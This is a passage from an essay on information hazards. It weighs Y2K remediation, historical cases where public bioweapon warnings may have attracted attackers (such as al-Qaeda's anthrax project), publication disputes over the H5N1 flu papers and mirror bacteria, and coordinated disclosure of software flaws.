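Finally, defenders say there were more failures than people noticed. Date errors would appear over months, as businesses ran quarterly and annual accounts, and Gartner expected some to last into 2003. Companies had no reason to publicise them. On the Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Bennett as saying that many people overseas were simply embarrassed.

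This explains why the night was so quiet, but not why the rest of the year brought no serious disruption. It may even support Quiggin's argument. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70 percent of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. If firms could fix faults that easily, many could have waited until the faults appeared.

Shared tools and late repairs therefore explain fairly well what happened in the large organisations and most of the countries, but none of the replies explains what happened in the small firms, schools and ordinary offices, where waiting was usually the better choice.

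### Failures that did happen

Several failures were more serious than a misprinted date:

- **Down's syndrome tests in Sheffield.** Software at a hospital in northern England miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, which affect the risk of Down's syndrome. Between January and May 2000, more than 150 women received wrong results. Several whom the hospital had told were at low risk were carrying babies with the condition.
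- **American spy satellites.** A ground station failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and the Pentagon could not process information from one of its satellite systems. Staff used backup procedures to meet the most urgent needs, and full service returned on 3 January.
- **Wind-shear warnings.** A system that detects sudden changes of wind near airports stopped working at eight American sites for about two hours. Severe weather during that time could have put aircraft at risk.
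- **Medicare claims.** By mid-February, contractors for the American health programme had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from providers who had not upgraded their software. They sent them back.

Some repairs caused new faults. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to prevent Y2K problems disrupted water and rubbish bills, and 20,000 customers received corrected bills a month late.

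The Sheffield case shows that fixing on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. A shop assistant knows at once when a cash register stops, but a wrong risk estimate looks just like a right one, and the hospital took almost five months to find the error. Without repairs in advance, there would probably have been more mistakes like this in medicine, pensions and tax, where people act on numbers they cannot check.

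### What the warning bought and what it wasted

Organisations would have repaired some of their software without a public campaign, because calculations about future dates were already failing. Britain's health service began work in early 1996 after screening systems ran into trouble. The campaign made others start sooner and do more. The share of the US government's most important systems that were ready for 2000 rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent by December 1999. In Britain, a quarter of businesses had not started by March 1998, but by October 1999, 86 percent of small and medium-sized firms had finished or were on course. Some of this progress would have happened anyway as the deadline approached.

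One change is easier to trace to the warning. Companies had been afraid that customers would sue them if they shared what they knew about faulty products. In October 1998 Congress passed a law, which came from a bill Bennett had introduced, limiting companies' liability for information they disclosed in good faith. This made it easier to share the fixes that helped late starters.

The work also had lasting side benefits. Before Y2K the Pentagon did not know how many critical systems it had. One region of Britain's customs service found it could do without almost 60 percent of its local administrative systems. However, organisations could have made these improvements without a worldwide alarm.

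The waste is harder to measure because no government published a proper comparison of costs and benefits. Robert Glass, the columnist in Communications of the ACM, suspected that 99 percent of the money spent on fixes was well spent, while Quiggin thought most of it was wasted, but neither had audited the spending. Accounts from two workplaces differ, though both are probably accurate. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, Quiggin recalls sitting on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports and had no date-critical systems. Its instructions still included checking the microwave ovens. In the comments on the essay, a former engineer of laboratory software described finding faults that would have affected pathology tests for millions of patients in Queensland.

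The warning was therefore correct about business software and largely a false alarm about embedded chips. Repairing the systems that paid wages and benefits, moved money and processed medical results was worth the cost, even if programmers could have fixed many faults after they appeared. Much of the checking of office equipment and simple devices was not worth the cost, especially by mid-1999.

The warning did little harm beyond this expense, because knowing about two-digit dates gave nobody a weapon. The more serious risk was a bank run like the one in Merton's parable. At least one bank ran out of cash and closed for a day, and a rural bank in the Philippines declared a holiday to limit withdrawals. Central banks and governments prevented anything worse, partly by publishing detailed evidence that systems were ready. The Cooperation Center found that bland assurances had not been enough.

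The rush to make repairs also created a security problem. Organisations gave outside contractors access to sensitive systems, and GAO criticised the US aviation authority for letting foreign nationals work on software critical to air safety.

Because of the preparedness paradox, many people remember Y2K as a hoax. The Conversation reports that climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists often cite it as proof that experts can't be trusted. No one knows how many minds this has changed, and people who already distrust experts have plenty of other examples. The embedded-chip scare made the hoax story easier to believe because the most dramatic predictions were wrong.

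The memory of Y2K has probably been useful to programmers. Many older systems count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and in January 2038 the count will become too large for them to store. The Senate committee predicted in 2000 that the publicity around Y2K would make such dates less likely to surprise anyone, and programmers have been replacing the affected systems for years.

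## Biological weapons: warnings that caught the attention of attackers

Public discussion of germ weapons might help someone acquire them, unlike public explanations of the Y2K bug, because some governments and terrorists are looking for ways to kill large numbers of people. In a few cases, such discussion reportedly caught the interest of someone who then tried to build the weapons. Bostrom called this risk attention hazard. The evidence is much better for some of these cases than for others.

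### Ishii Shiro and the Geneva Protocol

In June 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War, governments meeting in Geneva agreed not to use poison gas in war. Poland insisted on adding bacteriological weapons to the ban, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025). German agents had tried to infect enemy horses during the war, apparently without success, but no major power had a formal germ weapons programme. The treaty banned only the use of these weapons, so countries could still develop them.

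Ishii Shiro was a Japanese army doctor. Grunden and Tuovinen (2025), in *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, write that he read the Japanese delegation's report on the treaty and reasoned that governments would not have banned germ weapons unless the weapons had great potential. The army gave him a laboratory in 1932, and the next year his staff began experimenting on prisoners in occupied Manchuria. His organisation, best known as Unit 731, killed an estimated 3,000 prisoners at its main site and spread plague and cholera in China.

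The story about the treaty is plausible but poorly documented. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, introduces it with "it is said", although he had studied the programme for some thirty years. Japanese authorities destroyed many of the records after the surrender. *Factories of Death*, the London Review of Books' review of a history by Sheldon Harris, mentions only that Ishii began lobbying after he read a report about biological warfare in 1925.

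Ishii also had other reasons, or at least other arguments, for starting a programme. He spent two years touring laboratories in Europe and America, and concluded that Japan would fall behind without one. Barrett, in a popular account, says that Ishii persuaded his superiors by arguing that germs were far cheaper than large conventional forces. Harris, writing in *Military Medical Ethics*, describes how ultranationalist officers came to dominate the army in the early 1930s. Such an army might have welcomed Ishii's proposal whatever he had read. The treaty may have given him the idea or just helped him argue for it, and an ambitious army bacteriologist would probably have come across germ warfare anyway.

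### The al-Zawahiri memo

The best evidence that warnings attracted an attacker is a private message between two leaders of al-Qaeda. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul, bought two computers that had been stolen from an al-Qaeda office the night before the city fell. According to ArtsJournal (2004), one held nearly a thousand text documents and had been used mainly by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. American officials confirmed that the files were authentic, according to the *Journal*, as cited in Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. Cullison published a translation of the message in *The Atlantic* in September 2004.

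On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, after reading most of a book on biological weapons. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, reproduces the main passage. Despite the extreme danger of these weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies had said again and again how worried they were that people could make such weapons simply, from materials that were easy to get. He also believed that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against. He proposed looking for a specialist and listed further reading. One of the books on his list, *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), was itself a public warning by a bacteriologist who had worked on the American wartime programme.

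This is unusually direct evidence, because al-Zawahiri, who was in charge, gave his reason in private a month before the project began. He was also trying to persuade a colleague, though, which gave him a reason to make the weapons sound impressive. Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction did not begin with Western warnings about germs. The organisation had set up a committee on such weapons in the early 1990s, and bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) treats the projects as the result of a long-standing ambition. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The warnings probably drew a group that already wanted such weapons towards germs in particular.

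Al-Zawahiri and Atef started the project in May 1999, code-named it "Yogurt" and budgeted $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His replacement, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, worked near Kandahar for several months in 2001, until the American invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. Malaysian police arrested him that December.

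Accounts differ on how far the project got. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg studied the captured papers and concluded in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that the group apparently never obtained a dangerous strain or began laboratory work. A presidential commission reported the same year that the project had been further along and might have acquired several agents, but it admitted that its sources might be unreliable. A Belfer Center report by Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, describes a sophisticated project to cause mass casualties in the United States. Al-Zawahiri may well have been that serious, but the captured papers show very little progress.

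The memo now influences how people who work to prevent biological disasters discuss them. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) use it as their first example of harm from information, and ask students not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. They repeat al-Zawahiri's claim that al-Qaeda only became aware of the weapons through its enemies, but don't mention the earlier ambition.

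### A bag of sugar on television

Al-Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant, but William Cohen, then the US secretary of defense, is most often suggested. On 16 November 1997, during a confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

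Leitenberg thinks the memo refers to this broadcast, and a photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan. The Combating Terrorism Center article says only that Cohen was "possibly" the source. The memo describes repeated warnings, and many other Americans were warning about bioterrorism at the time. A popular slogan was that an attack was a matter of when, not whether. Cohen's broadcast may have contributed, but there is no good evidence that al-Qaeda would have behaved differently without it.

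Cohen's claim was also greatly exaggerated. Leitenberg estimated that more than twenty times the amount of anthrax Cohen described could kill between zero and 95,000 people in a city, depending on the conditions.

Anthrax hoaxes became much more common after the broadcast. The FBI told Congress that it opened 22 investigations into biological threats in 1997 and 112 in 1998. Almost all the threats were hoaxes, typically letters or phone calls falsely claiming that someone had released anthrax. Cohen's appearance may have contributed to the increase, but so may other events. In April 1997, seven months before the broadcast, someone sent a dish labelled "anthracks" to a Jewish organisation in Washington, and the police sealed off the surrounding streets. In February 1998 the FBI arrested a man in Nevada for possessing what turned out to be a harmless anthrax vaccine, and the arrest made national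 news. Hoaxers probably copied each other as well. Publicity about anthrax in general very likely encouraged the hoaxes, but nobody can say how many Cohen prompted.

Leitenberg complains that some statistics then counted the hoaxes as biological events, which seemed to confirm that the threat was growing. In his view, the inflated predictions of the 1990s were harmful as well as wrong, because they interested "the wrong audiences" in biological weapons.

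### The Soviet programme after 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. The Soviets then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian drug company. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

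One explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe President Richard Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its own biological weapons. The main source is Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who left for the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999), he wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. He changed his mind only when he visited American sites in December 1991.

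American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to tell Moscow that the United States was still secretly working on germ weapons. An earlier operation had fed the Soviets false information about nerve gas, in the hope that they would waste effort on it. If Garthoff is right, the US government was undermining its own renunciation. But no known Soviet document shows that these reports influenced the decision to expand the programme.

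Other explanations are at least as good. The Soviet Union had a germ weapons programme as early as 1925, according to Grunden and Tuovinen, so it did not need a new American threat to start one. In the early 1970s leading Soviet biologists wanted money to catch up with Western genetics, and they won it partly by promising new weapons. The treaty also had no inspections, which made cheating easy.

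The case provides little evidence about public warnings, because the American reports were secret and false. But it suggests how a belief about a rival can keep a weapons programme going, as happened with the atomic bomb. Britain began germ weapons research in 1936 because of intelligence reports about German work, although Germany's programme never became a priority.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

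In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin.

The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. According to the FBI's final summary, published in 2010, he feared that the vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was about to fail, and he expected an anthrax scare to rescue it. If that is correct, he carried out the attack to make the government take the danger of anthrax more seriously.

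No court tested this account. Ivins never confessed, and the evidence about his motive is circumstantial. The FBI had matched the spores to a flask in his care, but in 2011 a panel of the National Research Council found that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. In 2014 congressional auditors criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues also doubted that he could have prepared the material unnoticed. An insider is still a much more likely culprit than al-Qaeda, which, as far as anyone knows, had no dangerous strain.

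The letters led the federal government to set aside almost $30 billion for defence against bioterrorism within about four years. According to the foreword to Leitenberg's study, officials did this with virtually no analysis of the threat. Congressional auditors reported that the number of high-containment laboratories registered to work with the most dangerous agents rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008.

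More laboratories meant more people with access to dangerous germs, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, the attacker was someone who already had that access. The government also tightened background checks and security rules, so the overall risk may not have increased. But officials were not consistent about security. In 1999, while Cohen was still secretary of defense, the Pentagon began selling surplus laboratory equipment. Leitenberg describes how the sales continued until 2003 at about a tenth of the equipment's original cost, and how middlemen resold some of it abroad.

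### What the warnings achieved

Warnings helped to end the American germ weapons programme. In 1967 some 5,000 scientists petitioned President Lyndon Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later argued privately to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that germ weapons could give poor countries a cheap way to threaten American cities. He said the United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from pioneering germ weapons and showing others that they worked. He was describing what is now called an attention hazard.

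Nixon renounced germ weapons on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. Scientists had asked the government to give up the weapons, but the historian Jonathan Tucker shows in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that there were other reasons for the decision. A government review had found little military use for the weapons. The public was also angry about the army's secrecy, especially after nerve gas from a test site apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968. The scientists succeeded partly because the government hardly wanted the weapons.

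The renunciation made the 1972 treaty possible. Soviet cheating was a very serious failure, and the treaty still has no compulsory inspections. But most countries have never built these weapons. Leitenberg notes that official American estimates of the number of national programmes peaked at about 13 in 2001 and had fallen by at least a quarter by 2005. Grunden and Tuovinen attribute the rarity of germ warfare partly to deterrence and technical difficulty. They call the earlier Geneva Protocol only a qualified success.

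The warnings of the 1990s led to better preparation. President Bill Clinton became worried about biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a 1998 thriller about a germ attack on New York, and asked experts to assess the danger. By 1999 the government had created a national stockpile of medicines and a network of laboratories trained to identify dangerous germs. In October 2001 a Florida laboratory in that network quickly identified the first anthrax case, and health officials advised about 10,000 people who might have been exposed to take a long course of antibiotics. Without the earlier preparations, the response would have been slower and more people might have died. A vaccine that the government had funded in case of a smallpox attack later helped control the mpox outbreak of 2022.

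### Why so few attacks followed

Despite decades of warnings, terrorists have rarely used germs. CTC Sentinel's *The Biological Threat* (2022) counts 38 biological attacks among more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. A separate database, which also includes plots and attempts to obtain germs, lists 107 incidents up to 2017.

The main reason is probably that germ weapons are much harder to make and use than the warnings suggested. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but it could obtain only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax, and nobody fell ill when the group sprayed it from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. Even Unit 731, with thousands of staff and the backing of an army, had poor results by military standards. Its plague attack on the Chinese city of Ningbo in 1940 killed 106 people, and Japan had to risk flying heavy bombers at low altitude to carry it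 out. In 1941 Ishii told a superior that starting an epidemic was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". Tsuneishi reports that during a campaign in 1942, Japanese troops entered areas that their own side had contaminated. More than 10,000 of them fell ill and at least 1,700 died, mostly of cholera, after which the general staff lost confidence in the weapons.

Most terrorists also have little reason to try biological weapons. Guns and bombs are easier to get and more predictable, and a contagious disease could kill the attackers' own supporters. This may be why even heavy publicity can have little effect. Covid-19 showed the world how much damage a germ can do, more vividly than any official's warning. Yet in CTC Sentinel, Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek judged that the pandemic had probably changed the threat of bioterrorism very little. They thought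 it might encourage apocalyptic cults and a few other extremists but would put off most groups. This was an expert judgement made only two years into the pandemic, but it counts against the idea that attention alone produces attacks.

Still, the small number of attacks does not show that the warnings were safe. When deliberate attacks are rare, as in the earlier example, a warning can remove so little risk that one extra group of attackers could cancel the gain. Even if Al-Qaeda's project was unlikely to succeed, it could have added more risk than the warnings that prompted it removed.

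Exaggeration needlessly increased this risk. Al-Zawahiri was responding to the claim that germ weapons were simple to make, and his own project soon ran into difficulties that the claim left out. Officials could have argued for vaccines, laboratories and stockpiles by saying that an attack was unlikely to succeed but might be terrible if it did, which would have been more accurate and less tempting to attackers. But if advances in biology make these weapons easier to produce, attackers will be able to learn that even from an accurate warning.

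## How much detail to publish: hazardous biology and software flaws

Al-Zawahiri learned from his enemies' warnings that germ weapons were worth investigating, but the warnings did not teach him how to make one, as a warning with working detail might have. However, other scientists cannot check a warning that contains no detail, and defenders can do little with it. Biologists have mostly argued case by case about how much detail to publish, while software security researchers have settled on a routine and measured some of its effects.

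### Asilomar: stopping experiments, not publications

The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, postponed. He had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but in 1971 a worried colleague telephoned to object. Three years later Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and toxins, the other animal viruses.

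About 140 scientists met at Asilomar the following February and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. The riskiest permitted work required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The historian Luis Campos, whom Ornes (2026) interviewed for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human", though people now remember it as a model of scientists governing themselves. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and the participants began work on guidelines only after lawyers brought up liability. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued official rules in June 1976.

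The feared germs never appeared, and NIH began relaxing the rules within a few years. The letter may have been a false alarm, but it did little harm, since most of the research resumed within a year or two under safer conditions.

Scientists kept publishing freely throughout. The organisers had set aside the question of biological weapons and considered only accidents, so they saw no harm in describing the dangerous experiments in a journal.

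### The flu papers

That assumption no longer held in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. With US government funding, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

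In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the methods or the mutations. It had never asked for that before. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the full version would get it, but nobody could work out who would choose them or how to stop them passing it on. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but it lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing everything after a delay.

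At the end of March the board reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's revised paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revisions had made clear that Fouchier's virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air, and officials had briefed members privately on the risks and benefits. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged to produce the result the government wanted. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

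The attempt to suppress the papers was probably counterproductive. It kept the mutations out of print for about half a year, while newspapers around the world reported that scientists had made a deadly flu contagious. The coverage gave anyone looking for a weapon more reason to consider flu, and the papers were soon available too. But nobody is known to have misused them, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added the findings to a list of mutations it uses to judge flu strains found in animals. The board faced this dilemma because it didn't see the manuscripts until the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his at a conference.

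### American rules since 2012

Later American policy tried to catch such work before there were results to suppress. In March 2012 the government told its agencies to review seven worrying types of experiment on a short list of germs. In 2014 it gave universities similar duties. That year, after several accidents at federal laboratories, it also stopped funding work that might make flu viruses or two related groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted that halt in 2017, when it set up a special review for experiments that could create a pandemic germ.

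Few projects went through these reviews. The advisory board concluded in 2023 that the rules captured only a small fraction of the relevant work, according to Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). They add that the rules cover only federally funded research, and that the board stopped giving scientists technical advice on difficult experiments after the flu dispute.

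A broader policy, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order pausing federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a germ more harmful or contagious. He also ordered officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days, but they missed the deadline.

These rules don't settle what a scientist may write about a danger. In December 2024, *Science* published a study of how the H5N1 strain then infecting American cows could adapt to human cells, which restarted the argument of 2011. *Science* also published a very different kind of warning that month.

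### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. It could not evolve from ordinary life, and nobody can make one yet. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

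Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so the scientists reasoned that a reversed germ might go unrecognised, multiply in the body and kill its host. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking it, so it could spread through soil and water as an invasive species. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Safeguards would not help for long, because once someone had built a weakened version, engineering a robust one would be comparatively easy.

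The 38 signatories included two Nobel laureates and worked in nine countries. Some had wanted to make mirror bacteria themselves. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who was there, told Ornes. The foundation then awarded $4 million to a group that included Kate Adamala, whose name later appeared first on the warning.

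Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out in 1992 that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, and *Wired* raised the possibility again in 2010. Funders in America, China and Europe still paid for work toward making them. The early warnings were brief, the technology was far off, and the people who could have judged the medical risk were not involved. Glass recalls that the 2019 meeting had no immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

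#### From private doubts to a public report

The second round of warnings began privately. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, started funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt in 2019 to study biological risks, including this one. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman raised the same fears with ecologists and immunologists, who did not reassure him. Through late 2023 and early 2024 a growing group tried to prove the fears wrong. Before publishing, the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and several governments, and reached the Chinese government indirectly.

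They then had to decide whether to tell everyone else. A 299-page *Technical report on mirror bacteria*, released with the *Science* article, gives two reasons for going public. The first was that well-meaning scientists were likely to build the organism eventually if nobody objected, and might make it hardier just so that it would grow in standard laboratory broth. The second was that the scientists thought a warning would give terrorists little they could use, while persuading honest researchers not to do the hard parts for them. Building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and specialised suppliers, which a terrorist could not manage alone.

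In the small model's terms, the scientists thought that p was large without a warning and that h was still small. Waiting would have made the balance worse, because h grows as the technology gets easier.

The group kept its suspicion private for several years while checking it, but was fairly open once it went public. It described more than one possible route to a mirror bacterium and named the components it wanted nobody to make, such as a complete mirror genome. The difficulty of the work, rather than secrecy, protects against misuse. One signatory, the Harvard geneticist George Church, seems less sure that this is enough protection. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start with published work and "run with it". Even so, most experts think a mirror organism is still 10 to 30 years away.

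#### What happened next

Scientists responded quickly. In February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials at another meeting at Asilomar signed a statement that no one should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Two of the original signatories wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that, as far as their group knew, all research to make mirror bacteria had stopped. Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation, have said they will not fund such research. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the main British funding agency only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

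Official bodies have moved more slowly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that the organisms could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for a global forum to agree on "red lines". But no government has banned the work, and *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had not yet set out any policy.

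This list shows less independent agreement than it appears to. WHO relies heavily on the 2024 article. The National Academies held a workshop on the subject at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The scientists behind the warning helped found that charity, and Coefficient Giving helps fund it.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and questioned the value of raising an alarm so early. Other sceptics point out that some sugars on the surface of cells already come in both forms and that immune systems recognise both. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, wants to build a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, because it could produce long-lasting drugs. Adamala would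 stop at that point, because she thinks the path from there to a living cell would be fairly short.

Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror organisms, but the evidence on immunity is weaker. Researchers could settle part of that question without building anything dangerous, by testing how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that there may now be a way to detect mirror organisms.

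Still, there is unusually good evidence that this warning had an effect. Named people who had been working towards mirror life stopped, and funders changed their policies and explained why. Whether the warning prevented a catastrophe depends on whether mirror bacteria are as dangerous as the group fears. If researchers continue to hold back, nobody will run the experiment that would settle that question.

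### Restraint or openness

Esvelt helped start the mirror bacteria warning, but he is also one of the strongest advocates of silence about other biological dangers. He worries most about viruses. Thousands of people already have the skill to assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence, so he argues that a scientist who publishes the identity of a virus capable of causing a pandemic gives all of them a weapon. For that reason, he opposed an American programme to hunt for such viruses in wild animals. His two positions are consistent because far more people could act on a list of dangerous viruses than on the mirror bacteria warning.

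Gregory Lewis, first author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, has applied the unilateralist's curse to the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of the virus from DNA ordered by mail. The team wanted, among other things, to show that people could probably remake smallpox too, and that governments should take this seriously. Lewis suggested that other scientists might have had the same idea and decided against it, in which case the least worried group had decided for everyone. The work warned of the danger, but it also proved that such a virus could be rebuilt. A written argument would have conveyed much of the warning at less risk.

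Another argument for restraint is that a scientist who withholds a finding can still release it later, but nobody can take it back after publication.

Secrecy can delay the discovery that a threat is treatable. In 2013 California state health scientists reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known. They withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antidote existed. Other laboratories later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Sharing the material earlier would probably have ended the scare sooner.

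Secrecy also makes oversight harder. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, welcomed the mirror bacteria report because biosecurity experts had so often asked outsiders to trust them about dangers they would not describe. When experts withhold the details, outsiders cannot tell a careful expert from an alarmist or compare the danger with others that need money.

One government's secrecy can also look like preparation to another. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills exist in many countries. They want the United States to work openly with China and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects someone else of trying. They also advise officials to avoid statements that might start a competition. The Soviet germ programme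 after 1972 is a good reason to take that advice seriously.

Each side is right about a different kind of information. Defenders and the public mostly need to know that a danger exists, how bad it could be and what would reduce it, while an attacker needs to know which germ to use and what steps to follow. When these can be separated, a warning can describe the danger and leave out the instructions. The flu papers were hard to handle because the list of mutations was useful for surveillance and potentially for a weapon.

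### A form for deciding

Most institutions have no set way to make this separation. Atanda and colleagues designed one for a biosecurity centre at the research organisation RAND. The project leader answers two questionnaires, with 26 questions between them:

1. While writing the proposal, the leader says whether the project could produce hazardous information, who might misuse it and what good it could do. This takes less than half an hour, and a project with no such risk needs little more.
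2. Within eight weeks of starting, and before the halfway point, the leader fills in a longer form. It includes scores from 1 to 5 for how likely misuse is and how bad the result would be.
3. At the end, before publication, the leader answers both again in case the work has turned up something unexpected.

Managers place the averaged scores on a five-by-five grid and consult independent reviewers if they need to. The four possible outcomes are publishing normally, publishing without the methods or sensitive data, sharing the results only with people who need them, and not doing the research. For example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 2 would go ahead and be published without its methods.

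The main advantage over the flu dispute is that the first review comes before there is anything to leak. The grid works worst for the dangers that matter most here, because it puts a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance in the same box, although the second is a hundred times larger. Atanda and colleagues recognise this and recommend calculating the risk directly in such cases. The other weakness is that RAND makes the final decision about its own research, and a project's leader supplies most of the information.

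### What disclosure does to software attacks

Software security researchers have an advantage over biologists, because attacks on computers are common enough to count.

In the 1990s people who found security flaws often reported them privately to the vendor, the company responsible for the software, and heard nothing back. Some began publishing everything at once to force a repair. Most now follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when a patch is ready or the time runs out. The CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the patch.

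The deadline matters because publicity makes vendors release patches sooner. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang used records from CERT and the security site SecurityFocus to compare when flaws became public with when vendors released patches. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Raising a vendor's daily chance of releasing a patch from 1 percent to 2.5 percent, for example, would cut the average wait from 100 days to 40.

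Attackers also speed up once a flaw is disclosed. In a 2012 study, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, then at the security company Symantec, searched records from 11 million computers for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 flaws exploited this way, including 11 that nobody had known attackers were using. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterward, the number of attacks using a flaw rose by as much as 100,000 times.

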